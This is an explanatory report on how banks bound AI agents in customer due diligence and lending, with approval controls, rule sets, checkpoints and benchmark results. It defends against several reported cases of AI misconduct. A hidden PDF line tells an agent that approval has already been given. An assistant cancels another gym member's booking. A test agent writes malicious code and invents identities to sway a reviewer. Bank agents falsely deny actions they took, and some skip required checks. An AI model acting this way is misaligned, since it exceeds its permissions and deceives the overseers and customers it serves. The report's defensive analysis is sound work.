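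These figures concern customer service, so they are at best a rough guide to KYC. A due diligence file may take longer to review, but the agent may also run many more searches to prepare it. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so it has a commercial interest in making them look attractive.

The report also suggests that banks could cut running costs by more than half by using cheaper models for simple tasks, running fewer duplicate operations, passing less data between agents, and checking a sample of outputs instead of all of them. The first three mainly reduce computing costs. If human oversight makes up 70–75% of the total, even free computing would save no more than 30%. To save more than half, the bank would also have to cut oversight costs by roughly a third or more.

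Firms could achieve some of that cut without doing fewer checks. McKinsey attributes 60% of a task's cost to refining answers after the first attempt. Since computing makes up at most 30% of the cost, much of the refining must be people's time. An agent that gets the ownership chain right the first time would save the analyst from correcting it, and the analyst could still read the whole chain.

Sampling, by contrast, saves the bank money by leaving some errors in place. McKinsey mentions one bank that set a minimum of 80% accuracy when it tested AI outputs in onboarding. If a system only just met that standard, 200 of every 1,000 outputs would be wrong. At an invented price of 3 per check, reviewing all 1,000 would cost 3,000. Reviewing a random 5% would cost 150 and find about 10 of the errors, leaving 190.

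The bank has saved 2,850, or 15 for each remaining error. If the reviewer would have caught every error, sampling makes sense only when an error costs less than 15 on average. A misread postcode might cost less than that, but a wrongly closed sanctions alert costs more. McKinsey itself cautions that a regulated bank cannot treat the frequency of checks as a purely technical question of efficiency.

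A review's large share of total costs is also a poor reason to cut it. Suppose an agent's work on a file costs $1 and the human check costs $3, so the check makes up 75% of the total. If the price of computing then falls by 90%, the check's share rises to 97%. A manager who looks only at the percentage will feel more pressure to remove the check, even though it still costs $3 and catches the same errors.

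### Does cost pressure move the boundary?

So far, public disclosures offer little direct evidence that a bank has removed a required approval to save money. OCBC attributes its gains to faster research and fewer exchanges between the client, the relationship manager and the compliance team. If that is accurate, the bank saved time without changing who decides.

The pressure to reduce human review is easier to see in how firms and public bodies write about oversight. In both versions of its framework, IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. JPMorganChase argues that effective oversight does not always require a person to intervene in real time, and lists sampling, automated monitoring and later review among the alternatives. Lee expects human attention to move towards exceptions. These positions are sensible for low-risk work, but a firm can also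 use them to justify removing reviews that it finds expensive.

Banks are also under pressure to work faster, partly from the regulator. MAS and the private banking industry aim to cut the time to open an account from a median of about six weeks to within one month by the end of 2026. Because the target covers only the total time, banks can meet it by collecting documents sooner, hiring more reviewers or reviewing less.

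A bank can also weaken human sign-off while still truthfully claiming that a person approves every client. If it accepts 20% more clients, as DBS did, and keeps the same number of reviewers working the same hours, they have about 17% less time for each file. DBS has not said how its staffing changed, so this may not have happened there.

JPMorganChase and IMDA both recommend checking whether reviewers have begun to rubber-stamp the AI's output. JPMorganChase would review patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override, and IMDA's May update adds response times. If analysts used to spend eight minutes reviewing a foreign holding company and now spend 40 seconds, the bank has reason to find out why, even if they override the AI as often as before. Better summaries might explain some of the change, but probably not all of it.

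Legal requirements limit how far banks can use cost to choose which steps AI may take without a person's approval. Banks can give cost more weight where the law is unclear or leaves the choice to them, as with most alerts and small loans.

Staff cuts can be hard to reverse. Lee describes an organisation whose employees had to reconcile records by hand again during an outage, which raised the question of whether they still had the skills. A bank faces the same risk if analysts stop doing routine due diligence and later receive only the hardest cases. It might save on salaries for several years, then face an outage with 800 applications a day and few people who can trace ownership through a holding company.

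## System designs: how the boundary is written into the workflow

Even if a bank's policy requires an analyst to approve Alder's account, the account can be opened without her approval if the bank's software allows it. To enforce the policy, the bank has to build it into the systems that move the file, open the account and pay out the loan. Banks did this long before AI agents existed, and modern designs adapt many of the older controls.

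### Authority limits, two-person checks and Desktop Underwriter

Lenders and insurers give each employee an underwriting authority limit. A loan officer might approve up to 25,000, her manager up to 100,000, and a committee anything larger. Lending software enforces the limit by rejecting any approval above it. At a bank with these limits, Alder's loan would go to the manager. The limit has to apply to the customer's total borrowing, or the officer could split a larger loan into two of 25,000 and approve both.

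Another old control, which banks call maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, requires one employee to prepare a transaction and another to approve it. It catches mistakes and stops an employee from opening an account for an accomplice. If an AI agent prepares the file, the workflow still has two steps, but the reviewer is the only person involved, and nobody checks the reviewer's corrections. To keep the old protection in risky cases, a bank can require a second person to check any changes the reviewer makes.

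PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* extends the separation to a third task and argues that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment. It also describes approvals that cover only an exact amount, recipient and account. If a credit officer approves 50,000 for Alder, the agent can't raise the sum to 60,000 or change the account number.

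Mortgage lenders have delegated part of the credit judgment to software since the 1990s. Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, introduced Desktop Underwriter in 1995. The lender enters the application, and the system assesses the risk and checks the loan against Fannie Mae's rules, such as the maximum loan size. "Approve/Eligible" means the loan passes both tests. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks a rule. "Refer with Caution" means the risk is too high for the system to recommend the loan, though the lender may still underwrite it by hand if Fannie Mae's rules allow.

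Desktop Underwriter has no outcome called "decline", and the lender makes the final decision. Even a favourable result comes with a list of facts to verify, and the lender must resubmit the loan if the figures later change by more than a set tolerance. But the design can't ensure that anyone reads a referred file, and if a lender turns down every "Refer with Caution", the referral becomes an automatic refusal.

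### Case states and decision tables

In a modern workflow, each file has a state, such as "collecting documents", "checks under way", "waiting for analyst", "ready for decision" or "account open". The bank lists the permitted moves between states. If there is no move from "checks under way" to "account open", neither an AI agent nor an employee can skip the decision.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a design guide from Amazon Web Services, explains how a workflow can pause for a person's approval. The workflow issues a token, which works like a numbered ticket, and stops. A separate approval application shows the case to a reviewer, then returns the token with the reviewer's yes or no, and the workflow continues accordingly. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so the agent cannot return it itself.

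A decision table determines which cases need the pause. The one below covers small-business loans and reuses the cut-offs from the earlier loan example. The software reads it from the top and applies the first row that fits.

| Row | Condition | Outcome | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A required document is missing or unverified | Refer to an analyst | D1 |
| 2 | The loan is above 25,000 | Refer to a credit officer | L1 |
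| 3 | Probability of default is below 2.5% | Approve | L2 |
| 4 | Probability of default is from 2.5% to 21.2% | Refer to a credit officer | L3 |
| 5 | Probability of default is above 21.2% | Decline | L4 |
| 6 | Anything else | Refer to a credit officer | L5 |

An AI model may supply the probability, but the table determines what happens next. Compliance staff who can't read program code can still check the table. They need to check the order of the rows as well as the numbers. If somebody moved row 2 to the bottom, the software would automatically approve Alder's 50,000 at a default probability of 2%, even though neither threshold had changed. Row 6 covers cases that nobody planned for, such as a day when the scoring model is offline and returns no probability.

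### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

A bank could write a rule into its agent's prompt, the text that sets out the agent's task, never to open an account without approval. Or it could make the agent unable to open accounts. In Alder's case, the agent might be allowed to read the file, search the company register and draft a recommendation, while the account system rejects any request from the agent to open an account.

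An approval rule in the prompt is weaker than one enforced by the account system because the language model weighs the prompt together with everything else it reads, including the applicant's documents. A fraudster could hide a line in a PDF saying that the bank has already approved the application, and the agent might act on it. The account system never reads the PDF, so the hidden line can't affect whether it accepts the agent's request.

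Even without an attack, an agent that follows the instruction in 99.9% of files will fail to follow it about four times in a five-day week if the bank receives 800 applications a day.

SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on two incidents in 2026, describes a case at a gym in Melbourne. A man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then could not undo the cancellation. Presumably the gym did not allow members to cancel each other's bookings, but its software did not enforce this.

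The second incident shows that an agent's permission to contact a reviewer can matter too. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 122 safety-test runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The test caused no real harm. A bank can reduce this risk by letting its agent contact the analyst only through a fixed form for submitting evidence.

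The bank has to restrict who can change the evidence as well as who can take the final action. Suppose the agent can't open an account but can change the field that records whether a sanctions alert is closed, and the system opens accounts once that field is set to "closed" and an analyst approves. The agent can then mark an unresolved alert as closed, and the analyst may approve an account they would otherwise have questioned.

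Another gap appears when a junior employee can use an agent with more authority than she has. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that addresses this by checking the role of the user who started the agent at each tool call, and blocking the call if the user lacks the role that the tool requires. One of its examples is a group of loan agents at an American bank, in which the agent that assesses credit risk may flag an application for a human underwriter.

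The same software tries to detect attacks, and Quadri reports that it detected 89% of 1,200 hostile test inputs, which is the developer's own figure. By that figure, about 130 inputs went undetected, which is a good reason not to rely on detection alone. An agent that is fooled by an undetected input still can't open an account if it has no permission to do so.

### Policy as code

Policy as code means writing such rules in a form that software evaluates before each action. The bank keeps every version, along with tests that run whenever someone edits a rule. One test might create a customer file with an unresolved sanctions alert and confirm that no sequence of permitted actions leads to an open account. A cautious design blocks an action if any rule forbids it, even when another rule permits it, and also blocks any action that no rule permits.

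Turning the policy into precise rules can be harder than programming them. A manual may tell staff to review "complex ownership", but a coded rule must define the term. If the bank defines it as having any company among the owners, Alder qualifies because of Costa's holding company. The same definition would miss three cousins who hold shares on behalf of a fourth, though an experienced analyst might notice the shared surname and ask about it. Coded rules therefore work best as a minimum set of cases for review, with the AI and staff free to refer others.

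*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested a coded minimum in employee onboarding rather than customer onboarding. Of the 166 employee profiles used, 43 required human approval because they involved sensitive access. Without the minimum, the language model Qwen2.5 described the higher risk in its written assessments but sent none of the 43 for approval. Another model, llama3.1, sent all 43, along with others that did not need approval. With the minimum, both models sent all 43.

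The perfect score results largely from the design, because the software compared each profile with the policy and raised any answer that fell short. It can't lower an answer, so it can't correct unnecessary referrals. The test also covered only one process and two models from 2024, and newer models may do better. The more useful finding is that Qwen2.5 described the risk and then chose the wrong step. A bank can't assume an agent that writes a sensible memo about Alder will also send the file to the right person.

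Pacella and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on correct inputs and a correct policy. If the agent never discovers that Costa has political connections, a rule about politically exposed owners will not be triggered.

### SAFR: checking an agent's action before it takes effect

MAS published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. It wrote the paper with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR is an industry white paper and, as Baker McKenzie (2026) points out, is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. The MAS guidelines of October 2026 are separate, so a bank in Singapore can follow them without adopting SAFR.

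SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components, which exchange a single record called the governance envelope. The envelope records the agent's proposed action, the reason for it, and the supporting evidence. If an agent proposes to close the sanctions alert on Costa, the process runs as follows.

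1. Agent identity. The system checks that the request comes from a registered agent before it evaluates anything else. If the request claims to come from the screening agent but does not match that agent's entry in the register, it goes no further.
2. Controls repository. The system looks up the rules for this action. They can come from the law, the bank's own policies, the terms of a product or a mandate from the user. Some are exact, such as a limit on exposure. Others, such as whether the evidence is good enough, may depend on a probability.
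3. Disposition engine. The system applies those rules and chooses one of four outcomes, described below.
4. Audit log. The system adds the decision to a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The disposition engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, auto-execute it, or observe it, which means letting it go ahead and flagging it for monitoring. In Alder's file, the engine might deny an attempt to open the account while the alert is unresolved, escalate the proposal to close the alert, and auto-execute a lookup in the company register. Observing would suit the capture of Alder's bank statements, where staff can correct an error later. It would not count as sign-off for the account, because the account would open before anyone reviewed it.

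Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors for setting the outcome: reversibility, the money involved, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Most resemble the criteria firms already use to assign whole steps, but novelty depends on the individual case. For an agent that has closed 500 alerts on local names, a first Portuguese holding company is a new situation, even if the formal risk rating is the same. To notice this, the bank needs a record of what the agent normally does.

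The white paper criticises how firms escalate cases today. According to the passage Boksic quotes, an escalation is often "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. An analyst may miss the email, and the bank may later be unable to show whether anyone read it.

The white paper acknowledges a weakness in the envelope. The agent reports its own tool calls and checks, so an attacker could cause it to invent a consistent but false account, such as a search of the sanctions list that it never ran. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the traffic between systems. The recommendation is sound, though his employer sells software that keeps such records.

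Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. A newly built agent can produce an envelope before each action, while a gateway can intercept an existing agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is probably easier to add, but it shows the action more clearly than the reasons for it.

Firms have applied SAFR to payments, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. These examples show that the design can work in practice, but they provide little evidence about whether it reduces errors, because the participating firms supplied them. None of these uses is a decision to open an account or grant a loan.

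The identity check is harder when the applicant also uses an agent. MAS announced in November 2026 that it would help develop a protocol for banks to establish who a customer's agent is, what authority it has and what its mandate covers (The Business Times, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). If an agent applied on Alder's behalf, the bank would need to know whether the owners had authorised it to borrow 50,000 or only to ask about rates.

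### A rule set for Alder's file

The example rules below use SAFR's four outcomes and follow the stricter reading of the EU rule on accepting customers. A real set would be much longer. The example omits rules for adverse news because they would resemble those for sanctions alerts.

```
RULE SET 12

The agent may read the file, search registers and write drafts.
It may propose only the actions named below.
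Anything else: DENY (P1)

CHECK(action, file):
  needed = nobody

  if action is CONFIRM OWNERS
     and the register shows a company among the owners:
       add analyst to needed (O1)

  if action is CLEAR ALERT
     and (a birth date is missing
          or the birth dates are less than 20 years apart):
       add analyst to needed (S1)

  if action is SET RATING
     and the level of due diligence would change:
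       add analyst to needed (R1)

  if action is OPEN ACCOUNT
     and (an alert is open or an owner is unconfirmed):
       DENY (A1)
  if action is OPEN ACCOUNT or REFUSE ACCOUNT:
       add analyst to needed (A2)
  if action is OPEN ACCOUNT
     and an owner is politically exposed:
       add senior manager to needed (A3)

  if action is APPROVE LOAN or DECLINE LOAN:
       follow the loan table (D1, L1 to L5)

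  if somebody is needed:        ESCALATE
  else if action is CLEAR ALERT: OBSERVE
  else:                         AUTO-EXECUTE

WHILE A TASK IS WAITING:
  after 1 working day:
       give it to another authorised person (T1)
  after 3 working days:
       alert the manager and keep the file on hold (T2)
  if the evidence or the proposed action changes:
       cancel approvals and run CHECK again (C1)
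  carry out the action only when everyone needed has approved
```

On Monday at 9:00, the agent finishes tracing the owners and proposes to confirm them. The register shows Costa's holding company, so rule O1 requires an analyst. The agent has also found a name on a sanctions list that resembles Costa's. The birth dates are eleven years apart, and the agent proposes to clear the alert. Because the gap is less than 20 years, rule S1 requires an analyst for this too. The system combines both questions into one task and assigns it to the analyst.

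She is ill and does not answer. On Tuesday at 9:00, rule T1 passes the task to a colleague. He compares the list entry with the passport and sees that the birthplaces differ as well. He confirms the owners and clears the alert.

If he hadn't answered either, the team's manager would have received a warning on Thursday morning and the file would have stayed on hold. AWS recommends a safe fallback when a deadline passes, which usually means blocking the operation. Here it has to mean keeping the file on hold, because an automatic refusal would be a decision about the customer, and rule A2 reserves both refusals and acceptances for a person.

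The agent next proposes a high rating, which would move Alder to enhanced due diligence. Rule R1 therefore applies, and the analyst agrees to the rating. The bank asks Costa where his money came from, and his documents arrive on Friday. When the agent proposes to open the account, rule A1 no longer stops it, because the alert is closed and the analyst has confirmed the owners. Rule A3 does not apply because none of the owners is politically exposed. The analyst reads the whole file and approves, and the case system opens the account.

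The loan table sends Alder's 50,000 loan to a credit officer because it is above 25,000. She approves it. If Alder then asks for 60,000, rule C1 cancels her approval and she has to review the loan again.

These rules work only if their data is reliable. Rule O1 uses the register's own response. If it used the agent's summary, an agent that wrongly listed Costa as a direct owner would also switch off the rule that could have caught the mistake. Rule S1 is less protected because it depends on the software reading the passport correctly. Suppose the sanctions list gives a birth year of 1957 and Costa was born in 1968. If the software misreads his birth year as 1988, the gap grows from 11 years to 31, and the alert closes without an analyst reviewing it. The machine-readable lines on a passport include a check digit for the birth date, and checking the date against that digit would catch most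 errors of this kind.

### The reviewer's screen, reason codes and overrides

The analyst who opens Alder's task should see the exact action she would be approving and why the system sent it to her. The reason should be specific enough to show her what to check, such as "S1: birth dates less than 20 years apart" rather than "Medium risk". The AWS guide also recommends showing her the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, with the main factors highlighted so that she doesn't have to search through raw logs. The case system should fetch the passport and the list entry from their original sources, because an agent that misread a document may repeat the error in its summary.

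She needs more choices than "approve" and "reject". If the list entry has no birth date, the sensible response may be to ask Costa for another document. A screen without that option would push her towards a decision that the evidence doesn't yet support.

The analyst's answer also needs a reason code. She chooses it from a fixed list, so that the bank can count the answers, and uses a free-text box to explain a case that doesn't fit. Suppose analysts review 200 alerts that the AI proposes to clear, and they keep 12 open. If nine of the 12 have the code "two spellings of the same name", the bank knows which part of the screening tool to repair.

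The bank can't just copy these internal codes into a letter to the applicant, because a US lender must give specific reasons and "L4" isn't one. The bank also has to prevent staff who deal with the customer from seeing any code connected with a report of suspected money laundering.

The log of an override should contain the AI's proposal, the evidence on the screen, the reviewer's decision and reason, and when she opened the task and answered it. It should also record corrections to the data, because an analyst who thinks the agent has overstated Alder's turnover may correct the figure and rerun the score instead of rejecting the recommendation. The new recommendation then matches her view, and a log that counts only rejected recommendations would show no disagreement.

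Quadri's software makes its log tamper-evident. It uses a secret key to calculate a code for each entry, based on that entry and the one before it. If someone later changes the date of an approval from Tuesday to Monday, the codes no longer match. This only works if the key holder is honest, because anyone with the key could recalculate the codes. The bank should keep the key away from the team that runs the agent.

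### Sampling the automatic approvals

Under rule set 12, the software clears an alert on its own when the birth dates are at least 20 years apart, and marks the action "observe". A person still has to check a sample of these alerts. The case system should choose the sample at random after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor its operators can prepare certain files for inspection.

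The sample may need to be larger than a manager expects. If a reviewer checks 300 cleared alerts and finds no errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. If the bank automatically clears 10,000 alerts a month, almost 100 of those clearances could still be wrong.

A random sample also contains few of the cases closest to the threshold. The bank can check more of those, for example by reviewing every alert with a gap of 20 to 22 years. It should report these results separately from those of the random sample, since alerts near the threshold are likely to contain more errors.

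### Who may change a threshold

If someone changes the 20 in rule S1 to 10, the software will clear Costa's alert and every similar one without showing them to the analyst. The change needs the same care as a decision to remove the approval, although it may look like a technical adjustment.

The manager responsible for the alert queue is a poor choice to approve a looser threshold, because it would shrink her own backlog. She can propose the change, and a team that does not run the queue can then test it on past cases against the analysts' decisions. Suppose the new threshold would have cleared another 1,000 alerts last year, four of which analysts kept open. Compliance staff should read those four files before anyone approves the change. If one was a true match, the case for the change would be much weaker, despite the 996 reviews saved.

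Quadri's software lets individual organisations tighten a central policy but never loosen it. A bank could apply the same principle to its branches, letting them lower the 25,000 loan limit to 10,000 but not raise it. The principle is useful, but a lower limit may not improve decisions, because it leaves credit officers less time for the large loans.

The boundary can also move when no threshold changes. If a new scoring model gives 2% to applicants whom the old one scored at 4%, the loan table approves people it used to refer. Quadri includes a new model, an added tool and a weaker prompt among the changes that should trigger a fresh review. The software calculates a digital fingerprint of the approved agent and compares it with that of the running agent. If the two differ, someone has changed the agent.

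Reviewers can also loosen a policy by accident. Some systems let a person approve a type of action once and then allow similar actions without asking. AWS accepts this for routine work if each approval is narrow and the firm can revoke it. An analyst might tell the system not to ask again whether this Daniel Costa, identified by his passport number, matches this list entry. If she instead told it to ignore the entry for anyone called Daniel Costa, she would be changing the bank's screening policy. Even the narrow approval should expire when the list entry changes, since the new details might match him.

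### Widening or withdrawing the boundary

A bank can give an AI more freedom in stages. At first, the bank logs the AI's answers without showing them to analysts, so it can compare them with the decisions analysts make independently. The AI then makes recommendations that an analyst approves. If the results are good, the AI acts alone and a person checks every case afterwards, and later only a sample.

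The bank should decide before each stage what evidence would justify moving to the next. To be about 95% confident that fewer than one clearance in 1,000 is wrong, it needs about 3,000 checked cases without an error. Those cases have to resemble the ones it wants to delegate, because 3,000 correct answers about local companies with one owner are weak evidence of how the AI would handle Alder. The bank cannot remove an approval that the law requires, however strong the evidence is.

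Withdrawing an AI system's freedom to act alone should take much less evidence than granting it. One confirmed false clearance could be enough to send all alerts of that type back to analysts while the bank investigates. A new model or a new format for the sanctions list could also send alerts back until the bank has tested it. An on-call manager should be able to tighten a rule alone at night, but loosening it again should require the full procedure. The bank also needs enough trained people to handle the returned cases.

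Changing the rule does not correct files already processed. If the bank discovers in June that its software has misread birth dates since March, it has to find and recheck every alert that closed because of a wrong date. It can do that in an afternoon if the log shows which data, model and version of the rules the system used for each file. Otherwise, it may have to reopen every alert closed since March.

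## Tests of AI systems on due diligence and underwriting tasks

Before a bank lets an AI complete a step alone, it needs to know how often the AI gets that step wrong and how many of those errors would reach a customer. Published tests give the best support for letting AI act alone on narrow tasks, such as comparing two company names, and much weaker support on tasks that need judgment, such as working out whether a news article is about the customer or someone else with the same name. Few of the tests report the share of errors that would reach a customer, so it often has to be estimated from how the test worked.

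### Comparing names with a sanctions list

Most screening software uses fuzzy matching, which compares two pieces of text letter by letter and scores how similar they are. It can match "Havin Bank Ltd" to the listed "Havin Bank Limited", but it may also flag "Haven Banking Co.", which is a different firm.

In a US Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether language models are better at telling such names apart. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, a variant spelling, a similar but different entry and an unrelated one, for a total of 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o helped write the difficult variants, and eight other models scored every pair from 0 to 100.

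Compared with the best fuzzy method, the four larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models raised 80% fewer false alarms and found about as many matches as the larger ones.

The 11% gain in matches is relative. If fuzzy matching found 80 of 100 listed organisations, the language models would find about 89, and the other 11 could still open accounts. The models removed most false alarms, but a false alarm only delays an honest customer. If a model only reviews alerts raised by fuzzy matching, it can't find the matches that fuzzy matching missed, so the bank won't get the gain in matches.

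The models gave most pairs a score near 0 or near 100. The choice of cut-off therefore matters less, but few pairs have middling scores that a bank could use to refer them to an analyst. The bank would have to choose referrals by the facts of the case, such as a missing birth date.

The larger models took nearly half a second per pair, more than 10,000 times as long as fuzzy matching, though speed matters less in onboarding than in payments. When Allen and Hatfield used fuzzy matching for the easy pairs and a language model for the rest, the time fell by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy.

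The test left out people's names because officials had transliterated many of those on the lists from other alphabets, so its results are more relevant to Costa's holding company than to Costa. It also covered only ten Western countries. Half the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas almost no real applicant is on a sanctions list. A real system also has to compare each applicant with the whole list. If a model wrongly matched one pair in 1,000, a list of 10,000 entries would produce about ten false alarms per applicant.

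### Searching the news

Chernakov and colleagues tested their news-screening agent on four groups of people, using three models. Its final score for each person, from 0 to 1, represents how risky it would be to do business with them.

| Group | Average score across the three models |
|---|---|
| Prolific computer scientists, assumed to be clean | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Politically exposed persons | 0.06 to 0.09 |
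| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.73 to 0.86 |

The agent separates prolific scientists from sanctioned people well, but these two extremes are easy cases. A search for a scientist returns pages about research, and a search for a sanctioned person may well return a page about the sanctions. The test did not include a group of ordinary people who share a name with a criminal.

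The agent's identity question may also fail to distinguish those people from others with the same name. The question is how likely it is that a document describes "a person named" Daniel Costa, and an article about a different Daniel Costa fits that description. The bank can add a birth date or an employer to the search, but the article may not mention either.

The paper gives no error rates, but the average scores can be used to estimate a minimum clearance rate. People on regulators' watchlists scored 0.18 on average, so at most 36% of them can have scored 0.5 or more. With a cut-off of 0.5, the agent would clear at least 64% of them. Some of those clearances may be reasonable, since the watchlists include people who have only paid a fine. But if nobody reads the low-scoring files, no mistaken clearance will be caught before the account decision.

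CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese news report on the McKinsey study that estimated the cost of human oversight, describes a similar weakness. The study found that AI does better on tasks that data can easily verify than on judgments such as whether a client's account of their wealth is consistent or whether negative news concerns the right person.

Better data about people could help distinguish those who share a name. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a shift from matching names to matching context, such as the school a person attended. If an article mentions a kitchen company, for example, that detail would help identify the right person named Costa. The approach is plausible, but it still needs to be tested on many people who share a name.

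Some tests measure how well the AI answers questions but don't check the decision. In *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2025) describe a system they built to answer due diligence questions from linked documents. They report high scores for "faithfulness", which usually means that an answer sticks to the documents, and "relevancy", which means that it addresses the question. An answer could score well on both if it accurately summarised an article about a different person with the customer's name.

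### Insurance applications

In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) created 635 applications for small-business insurance and a 143-page guidebook of rules. The AI had to accept, reject or refer each application. In one example, a market uses half of the 12,000 square feet it leases for groceries, but the insurer covers only grocery areas below 5,000 square feet. The AI has to work out that the grocery area is 6,000 square feet and reject the application.

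Other applications lacked the deciding fact. The AI could sometimes find it in a simulated outside source, such as a property record. When the fact was not available anywhere, the right answer was to refer the case to a person.

The study compared a single language model, a model that first retrieved relevant passages from the guidebook, and a set of three agents. The agents looked for missing facts, searched the outside sources and checked the reasoning. The agents did best overall, and their advantage was largest on applications with several steps or missing facts. This matters for automation because if an AI guesses at a missing fact instead of referring the case, the applicant receives a decision based on that guess.

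A single accuracy figure from this test would not transfer to a real insurer. The correct answer was "reject" for 54% of the applications, so a program that rejected every application would score 54%. The researchers also graded explanations by how closely their wording matched a reference answer, so an explanation with the wrong floor area could still get a high mark.

In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as assistants to an underwriter played by another language model. Professional underwriters helped design the 300 tasks, which included deciding whether the insurer covers a type of business and choosing policy limits. Some tasks required several lookups in sequence. For example, to decide whether an applicant counted as a small business, the assistant had to convert a 2022 industry code to its 2012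 version, then find out whether the limit for that industry applied to staff or revenue.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the right answer in about 90% of tasks. GPT-5 reached 83%, and the two weakest models reached 30%. If an insurer acted on the best model's answers without review, about one in ten would become a wrong offer, limit or refusal. The results do not separate wrong acceptances from wrong refusals, and an insurer would need that breakdown before choosing whether to automate acceptances or refusals. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong, because the grader was another language model, which agreed with a human expert on just over 95% of a sample.

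When GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano recommended products, 58–66% of the time they named products that the insurer didn't sell. Software could easily catch these mistakes by checking each recommendation against the insurer's product list and blocking any product that isn't on it.

Mistakes about the insurer's own rules are harder to catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost always right when the correct answer was unsurprising, but only 66% of the time when it was most surprising. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. A bank's lending policy contains many rules that a model could not have learned in training, so a good score on general financial questions is weak evidence that the model will apply that policy correctly. Wrong answers also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is no reason for a reviewer to trust an answer more.

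Neither test involved lending, and public tests of agents on complete business-loan files are harder to find. An agent that applies insurance rules well might still misjudge Alder's cash flow, because assessing it requires forecasts as well as rules.

### The software around the model

In a bank's AI system, the harness is the software that supplies the model with information, lets it use tools and checks its actions. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested whether changing the harness affects how well the same model follows banking rules.

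Huyut built a simulated retail bank with rules that paraphrase EU law on subjects such as consumer credit and money laundering. Four models each handled 156 customer conversations in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 in total. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the agent neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done.

| Model | Fixed sequence | Agent chooses each step | Agent must search for the policy | Long customer history added | Second copy reviews actions |
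|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Qwen came first of the four models in one harness and last in another, while DeepSeek V4.1 hardly changed. These results suggest but do not prove that the harness affects some models more than others. Still, a bank that tests a model in the vendor's software and then runs it in its own has not tested the system its customers will use.

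The simulated bank never blocked a forbidden action, so every rule the agents broke would have affected a customer. The agents broke rules in 287 conversations, or about 9%. Wrongful refusals were rarer, at roughly 1.5% in the two harnesses for which Huyut gives a figure.

The agents did very well on simple procedural rules. They always checked a customer's identity when they should. They screened transfers correctly in at least 98% of cases, but in only 90% when they had to search for the policy. The agents broke a rule in 17% of conversations when the search failed to find a relevant section, compared with 10% when it succeeded.

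Most failures involved dates. Customers had 14 days to withdraw from a loan, and agents handled withdrawal requests correctly only 67–71% of the time, whichever harness they used. When a second copy of the model reviewed each action, the share of conversations with a broken rule fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, and wrongful refusals did not increase. The review made no difference to the withdrawal cases, probably because the second copy made the same mistake. Ordinary code can count days reliably, so a bank should use it for rules such as passport expiry or the 12 months after a customer leaves political office.

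In about a quarter of the conversations where the agent broke a rule, it told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then said that it could not. The customer's scripted second message assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged the false denial. An employee who checked only the conversation would still have recorded a correct refusal, so the employee also needs to see the log of actions.

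An agent can also reach the right outcome without making a required check. Huyut cites CXBench, a test of customer service agents in regulated industries, in which 80% of the runs with the right outcome followed a process that broke the rules. If an agent recommends accepting Alder without screening its owners, the bank has failed to do its due diligence even if the recommendation is right.

These were medium-sized models, chosen because a bank could run them on its own premises, and their step-by-step reasoning was switched off. More capable models may make fewer mistakes with dates.

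### Different answers to the same file

An AI can also give a different answer when it processes the same file again. According to The Tribune, the bank in McKinsey's report that required at least 80% accuracy in onboarding also required 70% consistency, meaning how often repeated runs gave the same answer. Consistency ranged from 72% to 100% across the published evaluations.

High consistency does not mean high accuracy, since a program that rates every customer "low risk" is perfectly consistent. An accuracy figure alone, such as the 99% that PYMNTS reports for Incore Bank, does not show whether the errors fall on the same files each time. The bank needs to know this because errors that repeat on the same files and errors that change from run to run call for different boundaries between what the AI may do alone and what a person must approve.

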